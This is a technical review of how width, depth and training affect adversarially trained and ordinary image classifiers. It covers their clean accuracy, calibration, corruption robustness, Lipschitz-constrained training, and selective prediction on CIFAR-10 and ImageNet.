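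The preference for deep, narrow networks probably isn't just a product of single-step training, because the rule for CIFAR-10 came from multi-step training and gives a similar ratio. With that training, robust accuracy also fell when the network became too deep and narrow. The point at which this happens on ImageNet is much less certain. In Xie and Yuille's multi-step ImageNet experiment, robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, but the deeper networks also had more parameters. None of the four studies includes a multi-step ImageNet comparison that changes only the arrangement of blocks and channels, which would give a better estimate.

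## What adversarially trained networks gain and lose elsewhere

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same shape. Larger networks often lose somewhat less of this accuracy. Most published adversarially trained networks are also underconfident, and many are worse at recognising unfamiliar images, although they cope better with some kinds of corruption. The main surveys of robust networks don't test whether size also affects calibration.

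### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks. It uses the published accuracy of a network with the same architecture if available, and of one with a related architecture otherwise. Related architectures account for 94 of the 184 matches. Many of the most robust networks use WRN-70-16, which has no direct match, so *VanillaBench* compares them with WRN-40-8.

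| Dataset and perturbation limit | Mean gap in clean accuracy, all matches | Mean gap, direct matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

A gap of 7.9 points is large on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 is 96.0% accurate, so losing 7.9 points would triple its error rate, from 4% to about 12%. One passage in *VanillaBench* puts the gap at 4.8 to 7.8 points for the 41 direct matches at 8/255, but the detailed results range from 2.2 to 15.8.

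The best networks lose less clean accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection, a WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its robust accuracy is higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% and shows that the 27% to 64% range *VanillaBench* gives elsewhere for these networks is wrong.

### Whether larger networks lose less

*VanillaBench* does not group its results by network size, but *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) allows a rough comparison by size. Grabinski and colleagues collected 71 robust models and trained most of the ordinary counterparts themselves. Some of those counterparts are poor; the ordinary WRN-70-16 reached only 87.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than some robust networks of the same shape. Six robust training methods appear at two sizes on CIFAR-10 with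 sound counterparts, but one of them used extra images for only one of its two networks, which leaves five to compare. Each table cell lists the smaller network first.

| Networks | Clean accuracy, robust training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 | 80.24%, 85.32% | 94.87%, 95.26% | 14.6, 9.9 points |
| ResNet-18, WRN-34-10 | 84.38%, 85.85% | 94.87%, 95.64% | 10.5, 9.8 points |
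| WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21%, 86.03% | 95.64%, 95.29% | 10.4, 9.3 points |
| WRN-34-10, WRN-34-20 | 88.22%, 88.70% | 95.26%, 95.44% | 7.0, 6.7 points |
| WRN-28-10, WRN-34-15 | 89.46%, 86.53% | 95.10%, 95.50% | 5.6, 9.0 points |

The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks shrank in four of the five pairs, but only slightly in two of those. Ordinary networks are near the accuracy ceiling on CIFAR-10, so almost any gain in the robust network's clean accuracy narrows the gap. In the remaining pair, the larger robust network was less accurate on clean images than the smaller one, and the gap grew by 3.3 points.

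The gap also shrinks with size on ImageNet, where one training method gave gaps of 16.8 points for ResNet-18, 16.4 for ResNet-50 and 13.0 for WRN-50-2. The ordinary accuracies used for ResNet-50 and WRN-50-2 are well above those Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported, probably because of newer training recipes. With those older accuracies, the gaps would be 12.0 and 9.6 points.

Any benefit from making networks larger seems to level off. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists three networks that Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and others trained on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 87.33% to 88.54% and robust accuracy from 60.73% to 64.20%. Adding another 36 layers to make WRN-106-16 left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 88.50% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

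More data had a much larger effect. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 had a clean accuracy of 85.29% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 91.10% when trained with 500,000 extra images. Its substitute in *VanillaBench* had an accuracy of 95.34%, so the extra images narrowed the gap from 10.1 points to 4.2.

### Less confident, but not better calibrated

Croce and colleagues found that most CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations are underconfident, with confidence below their accuracy, whereas ordinary networks are usually overconfident. The robust networks had an average ECE of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. The best temperature was below 1 for nearly all of them, which means their logits were too small. The exception was a network whose training maximised the margin instead of using a fixed perturbation limit.

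Underconfidence probably arises because adversarial training fits a network's probabilities to perturbed images. A network that classifies only about half of those images correctly learns to predict with low confidence, and its confidence stays low on clean images, where it is right far more often.

The worst-calibrated network was a WRN-34-20 with an accuracy of 85.14% and an ECE of 70%. Its average confidence must have been around 15%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess among ten classes. This network normalises its features and final weights, which limits the size of its logits.

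Temperature scaling removed much, but not all, of the calibration difference between robust and ordinary networks. Croce and colleagues chose each temperature to minimise ECE itself, so the remaining error isn't due to a poor choice of temperature.

Most networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations were also underconfident. Before scaling, one robust ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.41%, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary network. Scaling lowered the ordinary network's ECE to 1.11%. Only one robust network had a lower ECE after scaling, at 1.00%, and that difference is too small to mean much.

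The title of Grabinski and colleagues' study uses "overconfidence" to mean the average confidence on wrong predictions, so it only appears to contradict these results. Suppose an ordinary network gets 95 of 100 images right with confidence 0.99 and five wrong with confidence 0.80, while a robust one gets 85 right with confidence 0.70 and 15 wrong with confidence 0.40. The robust network is less confident in its mistakes, but its average confidence over all images is 0.655, almost 20 points below its accuracy. The ordinary network's is only three points above its accuracy.

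The ECE figures are harder to reconcile. Grabinski and colleagues report an average of 0.67 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be ordinary ECE, because these networks were highly confident and an overconfident network with 95% accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.05. The paper's definition includes an exponent that can give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, which may explain the discrepancy. Croce and colleagues' figures are more plausible.

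Confidence can still be useful if it is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Robust training makes confidence slightly worse at separating the two on clean images but much better under attack. On clean images, the AUROC was 0.93 for an ordinary WRN-28-10 and 0.88 for a robust one. Under a PGD attack, it was 0.96 for the robust network but only 0.28 for the ordinary one, which tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

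Grabinski and colleagues suggest that larger networks may also be better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. They compared precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct, at different confidence thresholds. On ImageNet, WRN-50-2 did best under attack and ResNet-18 did worst. However, a more accurate network scores higher on this measure even if its confidence is no more informative.

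### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and colleagues list these accuracies, averaged over all corruption types and severities:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| WRN-70-16 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 85.29% | 76.37% |
| WRN-70-16 | Adversarial, ℓ∞, extra images | 91.10% | 81.84% |
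| WRN-70-16 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 90.90% | 84.90% |
| WRN-70-16 | Adversarial, ℓ2, extra images | 94.74% | 87.68% |
| WRN-40-2 | AugMix | 95.08% | 88.82% |

Adversarial training helps networks resist corruption, but AugMix is more efficient. It trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and it gave the best result in the table with a network of 2.2 million parameters, less than 1% as many as WRN-70-16.

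The benefit did not extend to the robust ImageNet network that Croce and colleagues tested. A WRN-50-2 trained against ℓ∞ perturbations classified 34.60% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 38.12% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Both networks kept about half of their clean accuracy, so the robust one did worse mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks were generally much less confident in their mistakes on CIFAR-10-C than ordinary networks were. But when the corruption added fog or changed the brightness, contrast or saturation, the robust networks' confidence was a worse indicator of which predictions were wrong.

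Croce and colleagues tested out-of-distribution detection by using the confidence of CIFAR-10 networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, house numbers and textures. Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations generally had a lower AUROC than ordinary ones. Extra training images improved detection more for ordinary networks than for robust ones. Networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations did about as well as ordinary ones, and one that was also trained for detection did better. AUROC depends on how the images are ranked, so lower confidence on all images does not explain the losses.

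Robust accuracy also varied widely between classes, and images of deer were especially vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. The relative differences between classes tended to shrink as overall robust accuracy rose, though some training methods left larger differences than others with similar robustness.

Privacy showed no such trend. Croce and colleagues tried to infer from each network's confidence whether an image had been in its training set. Some robust networks revealed more about this than an ordinary network did, and others revealed less. The amount revealed depended mainly on how much more accurate a network was on its training images than on new ones.

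### Shape, data and objective vary together

The WRN-70-16 networks in the corruption table all have the same width and depth, but their results differ by up to 11.3 points. The perturbation limit and the extra images account for the whole range. Comparing WRN-70-16 with a smaller published network would mix these effects with the effect of size.

On Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, network size often varies together with training data and method. The three most robust CIFAR-10 networks are all WRN-70-16 or larger, and all used additional real or synthetic images. Several of the ResNet-18 entries come from work on reducing the compute needed for training. Croce and colleagues found that more robust networks were also more accurate on shifted images, but those networks often had higher clean accuracy and more training data too.

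Grabinski and colleagues compared two robust 18-layer networks of nominally the same shape, one of which reduced resolution with a layer designed to avoid distortion. That network's confidence was better at separating correct from wrong predictions on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.85 for the other. Their training methods also differed, so the layer may not explain the difference.

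A better test would be to train networks with a grid of widths and depths on the same images, as Gowal and colleagues did, with regularisation tuned for each shape. Measuring corruption accuracy, AUROC, and ECE before and after temperature scaling on those networks would show the effect of size itself.

### A possible common cause

A smaller local Lipschitz constant could explain both robustness and lower confidence. It limits how much small perturbations can change the logits, and it also limits confidence by restricting how much the logits can differ between images.

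Croce and colleagues estimated this constant by searching near each image for two inputs whose outputs differed most relative to the distance between the inputs. Among WRN-28-10 networks, the ordinarily trained one had the largest value at every layer. Among networks of different shapes, the more robust ones had smaller values at the output.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, tested the connection by controlling the global Lipschitz constant instead of the local one. They build each network f so that, for any two inputs x and x′,

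‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If an image is correctly classified with margin m, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

m / (√2 × L)

can change the prediction. With L = 32 and a margin of 4, this guaranteed distance is 0.088. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve the margin to 2 and L to 16, leaving the distance unchanged. Temperature scaling can therefore correct confidence but not robustness. Limiting L during training affects both, because the network has to learn a smoother function.

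Chiron and colleagues call a network "intrinsically calibrated" if its best temperature is 1, so that temperature scaling would change nothing. This is weaker than perfect calibration, since the network could still be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. They argue that some value of L makes a network intrinsically calibrated, because a very small L makes it underconfident and a very large L makes it overconfident. If, as they assume, the best temperature changes continuously with L, it must equal 1 for at least one value in between.

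Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) searches for L while the network trains. After each pass through the data, it finds the best temperature T on a held-out tenth of the training images and replaces L with L/T. Once L settles, LiST fixes it and trains for another 100 passes on all the training images. On CIFAR-10, searches that started from values of L between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3% of one another.

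The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without temperature scaling. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee that no ℓ2 perturbation up to 36/255 (about 0.14) changes the prediction.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ECE | Direction of error | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
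|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 4.72% | Overconfident | 0.28% | None |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.99% | 7.67% | Overconfident | 61.88% | None |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.14% | 23.02% | Underconfident | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.17% | 13.46% | Underconfident | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| Fixed L = 128 | 88.55% | 5.51% | Overconfident | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| LiST | 86.59% | 0.79% | Almost none | 43.29% | 34.52% |
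| LiST, larger required margin | 76.93% | 1.17% | Almost none | 53.04% | 63.06% |

LiST settled at an L of about 35 and had the lowest ECE. Temperature scaling might bring the other networks' ECE close to LiST's, as it did for Croce and colleagues' ordinary network, so LiST's more distinctive benefit is the guarantee. LiST also loses more clean accuracy on harder datasets. It reached 57.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with about 76% for ordinary 18-layer networks in Grabinski and colleagues' collection.

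The results support the link between L and confidence but not a simple link between confidence and robustness. Raising L from 1 to 4 improved robust accuracy because the network became much more accurate. The adversarially trained network had nearly the same clean accuracy as the first LiST network and 18.6 points higher robust accuracy, yet it was overconfident, so adversarial training doesn't always cause underconfidence. Its 200 training passes may have been enough to fit even the perturbed training images closely, which is when Guo and colleagues' mechanism produces overconfidence.

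Chiron and colleagues used only ResNet-18, although they expect the right L to depend on the architecture. Depth directly affects their design because L is the product of the limits on how much each of 18 layers can stretch its input. With L at 35, each layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to about 1.22. A network with twice as many layers would have to keep each factor to about 1.10 for the same L, while widening the layers would not change the limit. Only training networks of several depths and widths would show whether deeper or wider ones settle at the same L, and how accurate and robust they are when they do.

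## Published classifiers on shifted and unfamiliar images

Testing published networks takes much less compute than training networks of many widths and depths, so studies of published classifiers can cover hundreds of models and many kinds of test image. But published networks usually differ in training as well as in width and depth. In these studies, larger residual networks are more accurate on shifted images, mostly because they are more accurate in general. Within a family, larger networks tend to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary ImageNet images, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted images.

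### Depth and corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measured how well published networks handle the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. They compared each network with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, because some corruptions do more damage than others. For each corruption, they added up the network's error rates at the five severity levels and divided by the same total for AlexNet. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage.

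A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any image. Relative mCE allows for this by counting only the increase in error over clean images. For one corruption it is

Σ_s (E_s − E_clean) / Σ_s (A_s − A_clean)

where E_s is the network's error at severity s and A_s is AlexNet's.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
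| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Multiplying the scores by AlexNet's error rates converts them back to ordinary error rates. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, ResNet-18 misclassifies about 67% of corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. The deeper network's advantage is therefore about 6 points on corrupted images and 6.3 points on clean ones. It is more accurate in general, but it loses about as much accuracy to corruption as ResNet-18 does. The difference depends on the type of corruption. ResNet-50 loses less accuracy than ResNet-18 to fog (30 points against 34) but more to elastic distortion (31 against 28), which stretches small parts of the image.

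ResNet-50 is deeper than ResNet-18 and also uses bottleneck blocks, which ResNet-18 does not. In the other two pairs, the larger network improves on relative mCE too. ResNeXt is a residual network whose blocks split their channels into groups. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that more depth and width may bring further gains, but they did not vary the two separately.

Another test used short sequences in which each image differs slightly from the one before. When the picture gradually changed scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, compared with about 11.3% for ResNet-50. Over ten kinds of gradual change, ResNet-50's predictions changed about a fifth less often on average than ResNet-18's, and its error on unaltered images is also about a fifth lower.

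### The line between ordinary and shifted accuracy

Corruptions added by software may not represent the changes that photographs undergo in practice. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on new, unmodified images as well as corrupted ones. One test set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.

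All 78 models with ordinary training were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test images, but the size of the drop was very predictable. After converting each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), Taori and colleagues found that the models lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² of 1.00. For ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, r² was 0.95.

This led them to define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats the line:

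ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. If the line predicts 65% for a network that scores 66%, the network's effective robustness is one percentage point. A change in width or depth that raises both accuracies along the line is still useful, but the network's effective robustness stays at zero.

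*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. On CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, 1,060 models fitted a line with an R² of 0.997. The models included logistic regression and nearest neighbours as well as deep networks. For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, regularisation or optimiser, stopping its training early, or training it on less data moved it along the line but not away from it.

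Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple case. Two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. The inputs of each class form a round cloud with spread σ in d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Now suppose that a shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the spread by γ. Putting these values into the formula and undoing Φ gives

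Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term shrinks roughly as 1/√d. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier, however it was trained. With a slope of 0.7, raising ordinary accuracy from 90% to 95% raises shifted accuracy by 6 points, from 81.5% to 87.5%.

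If residual networks follow such a line, an extra point of ordinary accuracy brings the same gain on shifted images whether it comes from width, depth or better training. Ordinary accuracy is then also a good guide to which shape will do better after the shift. But even with an r² close to 1 across models from very weak to very strong, networks with equal ordinary accuracy can still differ by a point or two on shifted images, as some do in Taori and colleagues' results.

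### Where the line fails

The derivation requires the classifier to be independent of the shift. If an adversary who knows θ chooses Δ to do the most damage, models with equal ordinary accuracy may differ greatly in robust accuracy. This agrees with the results on adversarial training, where robust accuracy depends heavily on how a network was trained.

Extra training data can also contain information about the shift. Taori and colleagues found that most models with clearly positive effective robustness on new test sets had been trained on much more data than standard ImageNet contains. However, more data does not always increase effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. Training on only part of ImageNet, from 1/2 down to 1/32 of the data, lowered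 accuracy without changing effective robustness.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 for noise of equal strength in every direction, but 0.93 for noise that varied in the same directions as the CIFAR-10 images. In their simple model, the linear relationship also breaks down if noise changes the shape of the data clouds and not just their size. Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can depend on different directions, and equal noise in all directions then harms one more than the other. The fits were closer on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version of the same corruptions.

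The linear relationship is also less precise on some practical tasks. For animal photographs from automatic cameras in new locations, the linear fit had an R² of 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. Results on tissue images from a new hospital did not follow a precise line.

ImageNet-A shows how the choice of test images can create an apparent advantage for larger networks. The dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Comparing ResNet-50 with a deeper or wider network on these images is therefore biased against ResNet-50.

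Performance on one kind of shift may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. Among models that had special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

### Width and depth in published residual networks

Taori and colleagues' results include several residual networks that differ mainly in width or depth. Five belong to the Big Transfer (BiT) family, which its developers trained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. For the BiT networks in the table, the larger dataset was the ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes. The name R50x3 means a network with 50 layers and three times the standard width. The last column is an average over 38 types of corruption, more than twice as many as in ImageNet-C's main set.

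| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 76.13% | −0.77 points | 41.59% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5M | 77.37% | +0.01 points | 46.06% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2M | 78.31% | +0.27 points | 47.81% |
| WRN-50-2 | 68.9M | 78.47% | −0.61 points | 46.23% |
| BiT R50x1 | 25.5M | 80.40% | −0.63 points | 52.21% |
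| BiT R101x1 | 44.5M | 82.52% | −0.42 points | 58.28% |
| BiT R50x3 | 217.3M | 84.15% | −0.76 points | 60.23% |
| BiT R101x3 | 387.9M | 84.78% | −1.35 points | 63.44% |
| BiT R152x4 | 936.5M | 85.18% | −0.31 points | 67.26% |

Widening R50x1 to R50x3 raises accuracy on corrupted images by 8.0 points. Deepening R50x1 to R101x1 raises it by 6.1 points, and R101x1 has only about a fifth of R50x3's parameters. For each point gained on ordinary images, deepening adds 2.9 points on corrupted images when going from R50x1 to R101x1 and 5.1 points from R50x3 to R101x3, while the two widening steps add only 2.1 to 2.3 points. The difference remains after converting the accuracies to logits, so it isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

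ResNet-152 and WRN-50-2 show the same pattern. Their ordinary accuracies are almost equal, but ResNet-152, which is deeper and has slightly fewer parameters, is 1.6 points more accurate on the corrupted images. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 is also closer to, or slightly above, what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The 0.88-point difference on ImageNetV2 is less convincing, because an accuracy of around two thirds on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a point. Among the BiT networks, size has no consistent effect on effective robustness.

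These results suggest that depth helps on corrupted images, but differences in training can have just as large an effect. Taori and colleagues' collection contains a second published ResNet-152 with lower ordinary accuracy (77.39%) but higher accuracy on corrupted images (49.98%). The two ResNet-152s have nominally the same shape, but their accuracy on corrupted images differs by 2.2 points, more than the gap between ResNet-152 and WRN-50-2.

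Accuracy varies even more among versions of ResNet-50. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 41.59% of the corrupted images correctly, BiT's R50x1 52.21%, and a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods of altering images, 58.29%. These networks have the same number of layers and channels, so training accounts for the range of almost 17 points. BiT's largest network has 37 times as many parameters as its smallest and scores 15 points higher. Comparisons within BiT are more reliable than those between families because its networks were trained similarly, but there is only one network of each size.

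WRN-50-2 did score higher than ResNet-152, 26.1% against 22.5%, when Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over four PGD attacks with very small perturbation limits. Both networks had ordinary training, and plain PGD can make a confident network look more robust than it is, so this result is only weak evidence that the wide network is more robust.

### Calibration of larger and smaller models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. They fitted a temperature for each model on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions.

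On ordinary ImageNet images, larger models within most families were more accurate but had higher ECE after temperature scaling. One exception was a family of ResNeXts trained on social media images with hashtags as labels, in which larger models had higher accuracy and lower ECE. Vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks of the same accuracy, and changing the size of a BiT network could not remove this difference.

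Minderer and colleagues give these ECEs for two BiT networks, after temperature scaling:

| First training dataset | ECE of R50x1 | ECE of R101x3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 (300 million images) | 1.85% | 2.36% |

The larger network is worse by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but it has twice the layers and three times the channels, so these figures cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width. Comparing R50x3 with R50x1 would give the effect of width, and comparing it with R101x3 would give the effect of depth. Minderer and colleagues include R50x3 in their plots but state ECEs only for the two networks above.

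The length of training had an effect of similar size. Training R101x3 for longer before fine-tuning lowered its error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Using a larger dataset for the same number of steps had little consistent effect. A large published model may therefore be worse calibrated than a small one partly because it trained for longer.

On ImageNet-C, ECE rose with corruption severity. It generally rose more slowly for larger models, and at high severity the larger models in most families had lower ECE than the smaller ones. The trend was clearest after temperature scaling on clean images.

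Differences in accuracy probably explain much of the reversal. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. Under corruption, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so the gap widens. In Taori and colleagues' results, accuracy falls by 28 points for BiT R50x1 and by 18 for R152x4. If confidence fell half as far as accuracy in each case, the gaps would be 14 and 9 points. The larger network would then be better calibrated simply because its accuracy fell less.

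Without temperature scaling, calibration results on corrupted images can be misleading. Minderer and colleagues describe a family of EfficientNets trained with label smoothing, which replaces part of each correct label with a uniform spread over all classes. These networks were underconfident on clean images, so their ECE at first improved as corruption lowered their accuracy towards their confidence. Training without label smoothing and then fitting a temperature gave the lowest ECE at every severity. Corruption could also misleadingly lower the ECE of the many adversarially trained networks that are underconfident on clean images.

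### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

Two errors affect any estimate of ECE. Wide bins can make the estimate too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel. Bins with few predictions make it too high. Chance alone will separate such a bin's accuracy from its average confidence, and these gaps add up instead of cancelling because ECE takes their absolute values.

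For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, Minderer and colleagues give the second error exactly. In a bin with n_i predictions, the squared gap is too large on average by

(Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C]) / n_i

where C is the confidence of a prediction and A is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Var[A] equals a(1 − a) for a bin with accuracy a, so it is largest at an accuracy of 50% and falls to zero at 100%. Accurate models therefore have a smaller upward error. The covariance term helps them further if their confidence is also better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. With ten times as many bins, each has a tenth of the predictions, and the average error is about ten times as large.

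This can reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose each network's confidence is the same for every image, apart from tiny differences that determine the bins. Network A is 70% accurate and overconfident by 0.5 points, while network B is 90% accurate and overconfident by 1 point. With 40,000 test images, the expected estimates are roughly as follows.

| Network | Accuracy | True ECE | Estimate with 10 bins | Estimate with 100 bins |
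|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| B | 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The less accurate network correctly appears better calibrated with 10 bins, but worse calibrated with 100. Minderer and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among real BiT networks. After temperature scaling, ECE changed nearly linearly with classification error, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins.

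The upward error in the ECE estimate affects the two findings about size differently. Larger networks are more accurate on ordinary images, so the error is smaller for them. It therefore cannot explain their higher ECE, and may even have hidden part of the difference. On corrupted images, the smaller network's accuracy may be close to 50%, where the error reaches about 2 points with 100 bins of 400 images. Some of the larger networks' advantage on these images could therefore come from the estimate.

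Minderer and colleagues checked their results with other numbers of bins, and with NLL and the Brier score, which need no bins. The comparisons between families changed little. But NLL and the Brier score also depend on accuracy, so they cannot by themselves confirm a small difference in calibration between two sizes of network.

### When a classifier can abstain

In selective prediction, a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low, for example by passing the image to a person. Each abstention has a cost, and each wrong answer has a higher one. The average cost per image is

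c_wrong × (share answered wrongly) + c_abstain × (share declined)

Minderer and colleagues tested whether a more accurate network is better than a better-calibrated one when a classifier can abstain and both errors and abstentions have a cost. They compared BiT R152x4, whose error was 8 percentage points lower, with R50x1, whose ECE was 0.9 points lower. R152x4 had the lower total cost at every cost ratio they tested, up to an abstention rate of 70%. Results were similar for the other model families, and Minderer and colleagues advise choosing the most accurate model available in this situation.

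Suppose a smaller and a larger network each abstain on the 300 images out of 1,000 where they are least confident, and that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and an abstention a penalty of 1. If the smaller network gets 60 of its remaining 700 images wrong and the larger gets 35 wrong, their total penalties are 900 and 650, including 300 each for abstaining. At a fixed abstention rate, the network that makes fewer mistakes on the images it answers always has the lower total. The number of mistakes depends on the network's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its predictions, not on whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time.

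Calibration matters more when confidence is used to decide whether to abstain. With the same penalties, the best rule is to abstain whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a network's confidence is 0.92 but it is right only 85% of the time, it will answer, with an expected penalty of 1.5 instead of the penalty of 1 for abstaining. An ECE difference of 0.9 points would rarely cause mistakes this large, but the overconfidence of residual networks before temperature scaling, or on shifted images, easily could.

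Accurate models can also differ greatly in how they rank their predictions. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* tested 523 published ImageNet classifiers.

This 2023 survey found a vision transformer that was 99% accurate on the 47% of images where it was most confident, and 95% accurate on the most confident 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a competing convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy, however many of its less confident predictions were excluded. Some of its most confident predictions must therefore be wrong, and excluding less confident ones cannot remove those errors. So Minderer and colleagues' advice to prefer the more accurate model is safer within a model family than between families.

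### Images from unknown classes

A network should have low confidence on images from unknown classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always have high confidence on inputs far enough from the training data.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions. Within each region, its logits are an affine function of the input, which means a matrix times the input plus a constant. Shortcuts do not change this, and neither does batch normalisation once training is over, so the argument covers ordinary residual networks. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on the logits are

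f(tx) = t × Vx + a

where V and a are fixed. Unless the two highest logits grow at exactly the same rate, the gap between them keeps increasing with t, and the confidence approaches 1. In a two-class network where the gap is 0.5 × t, the confidence is 0.62 at t = 1, 0.92 at t = 5 and 0.993 at t = 10.

The argument works for any number of layers and channels, so making a network wider or deeper cannot remove the problem. But it implies much less about photographs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that image inputs are bounded, so confidence cannot become arbitrarily high. A pixel value cannot exceed 255, so t soon reaches its limit. The theorem therefore does not show that a network trained on animals must be confident about a photograph of a house number.

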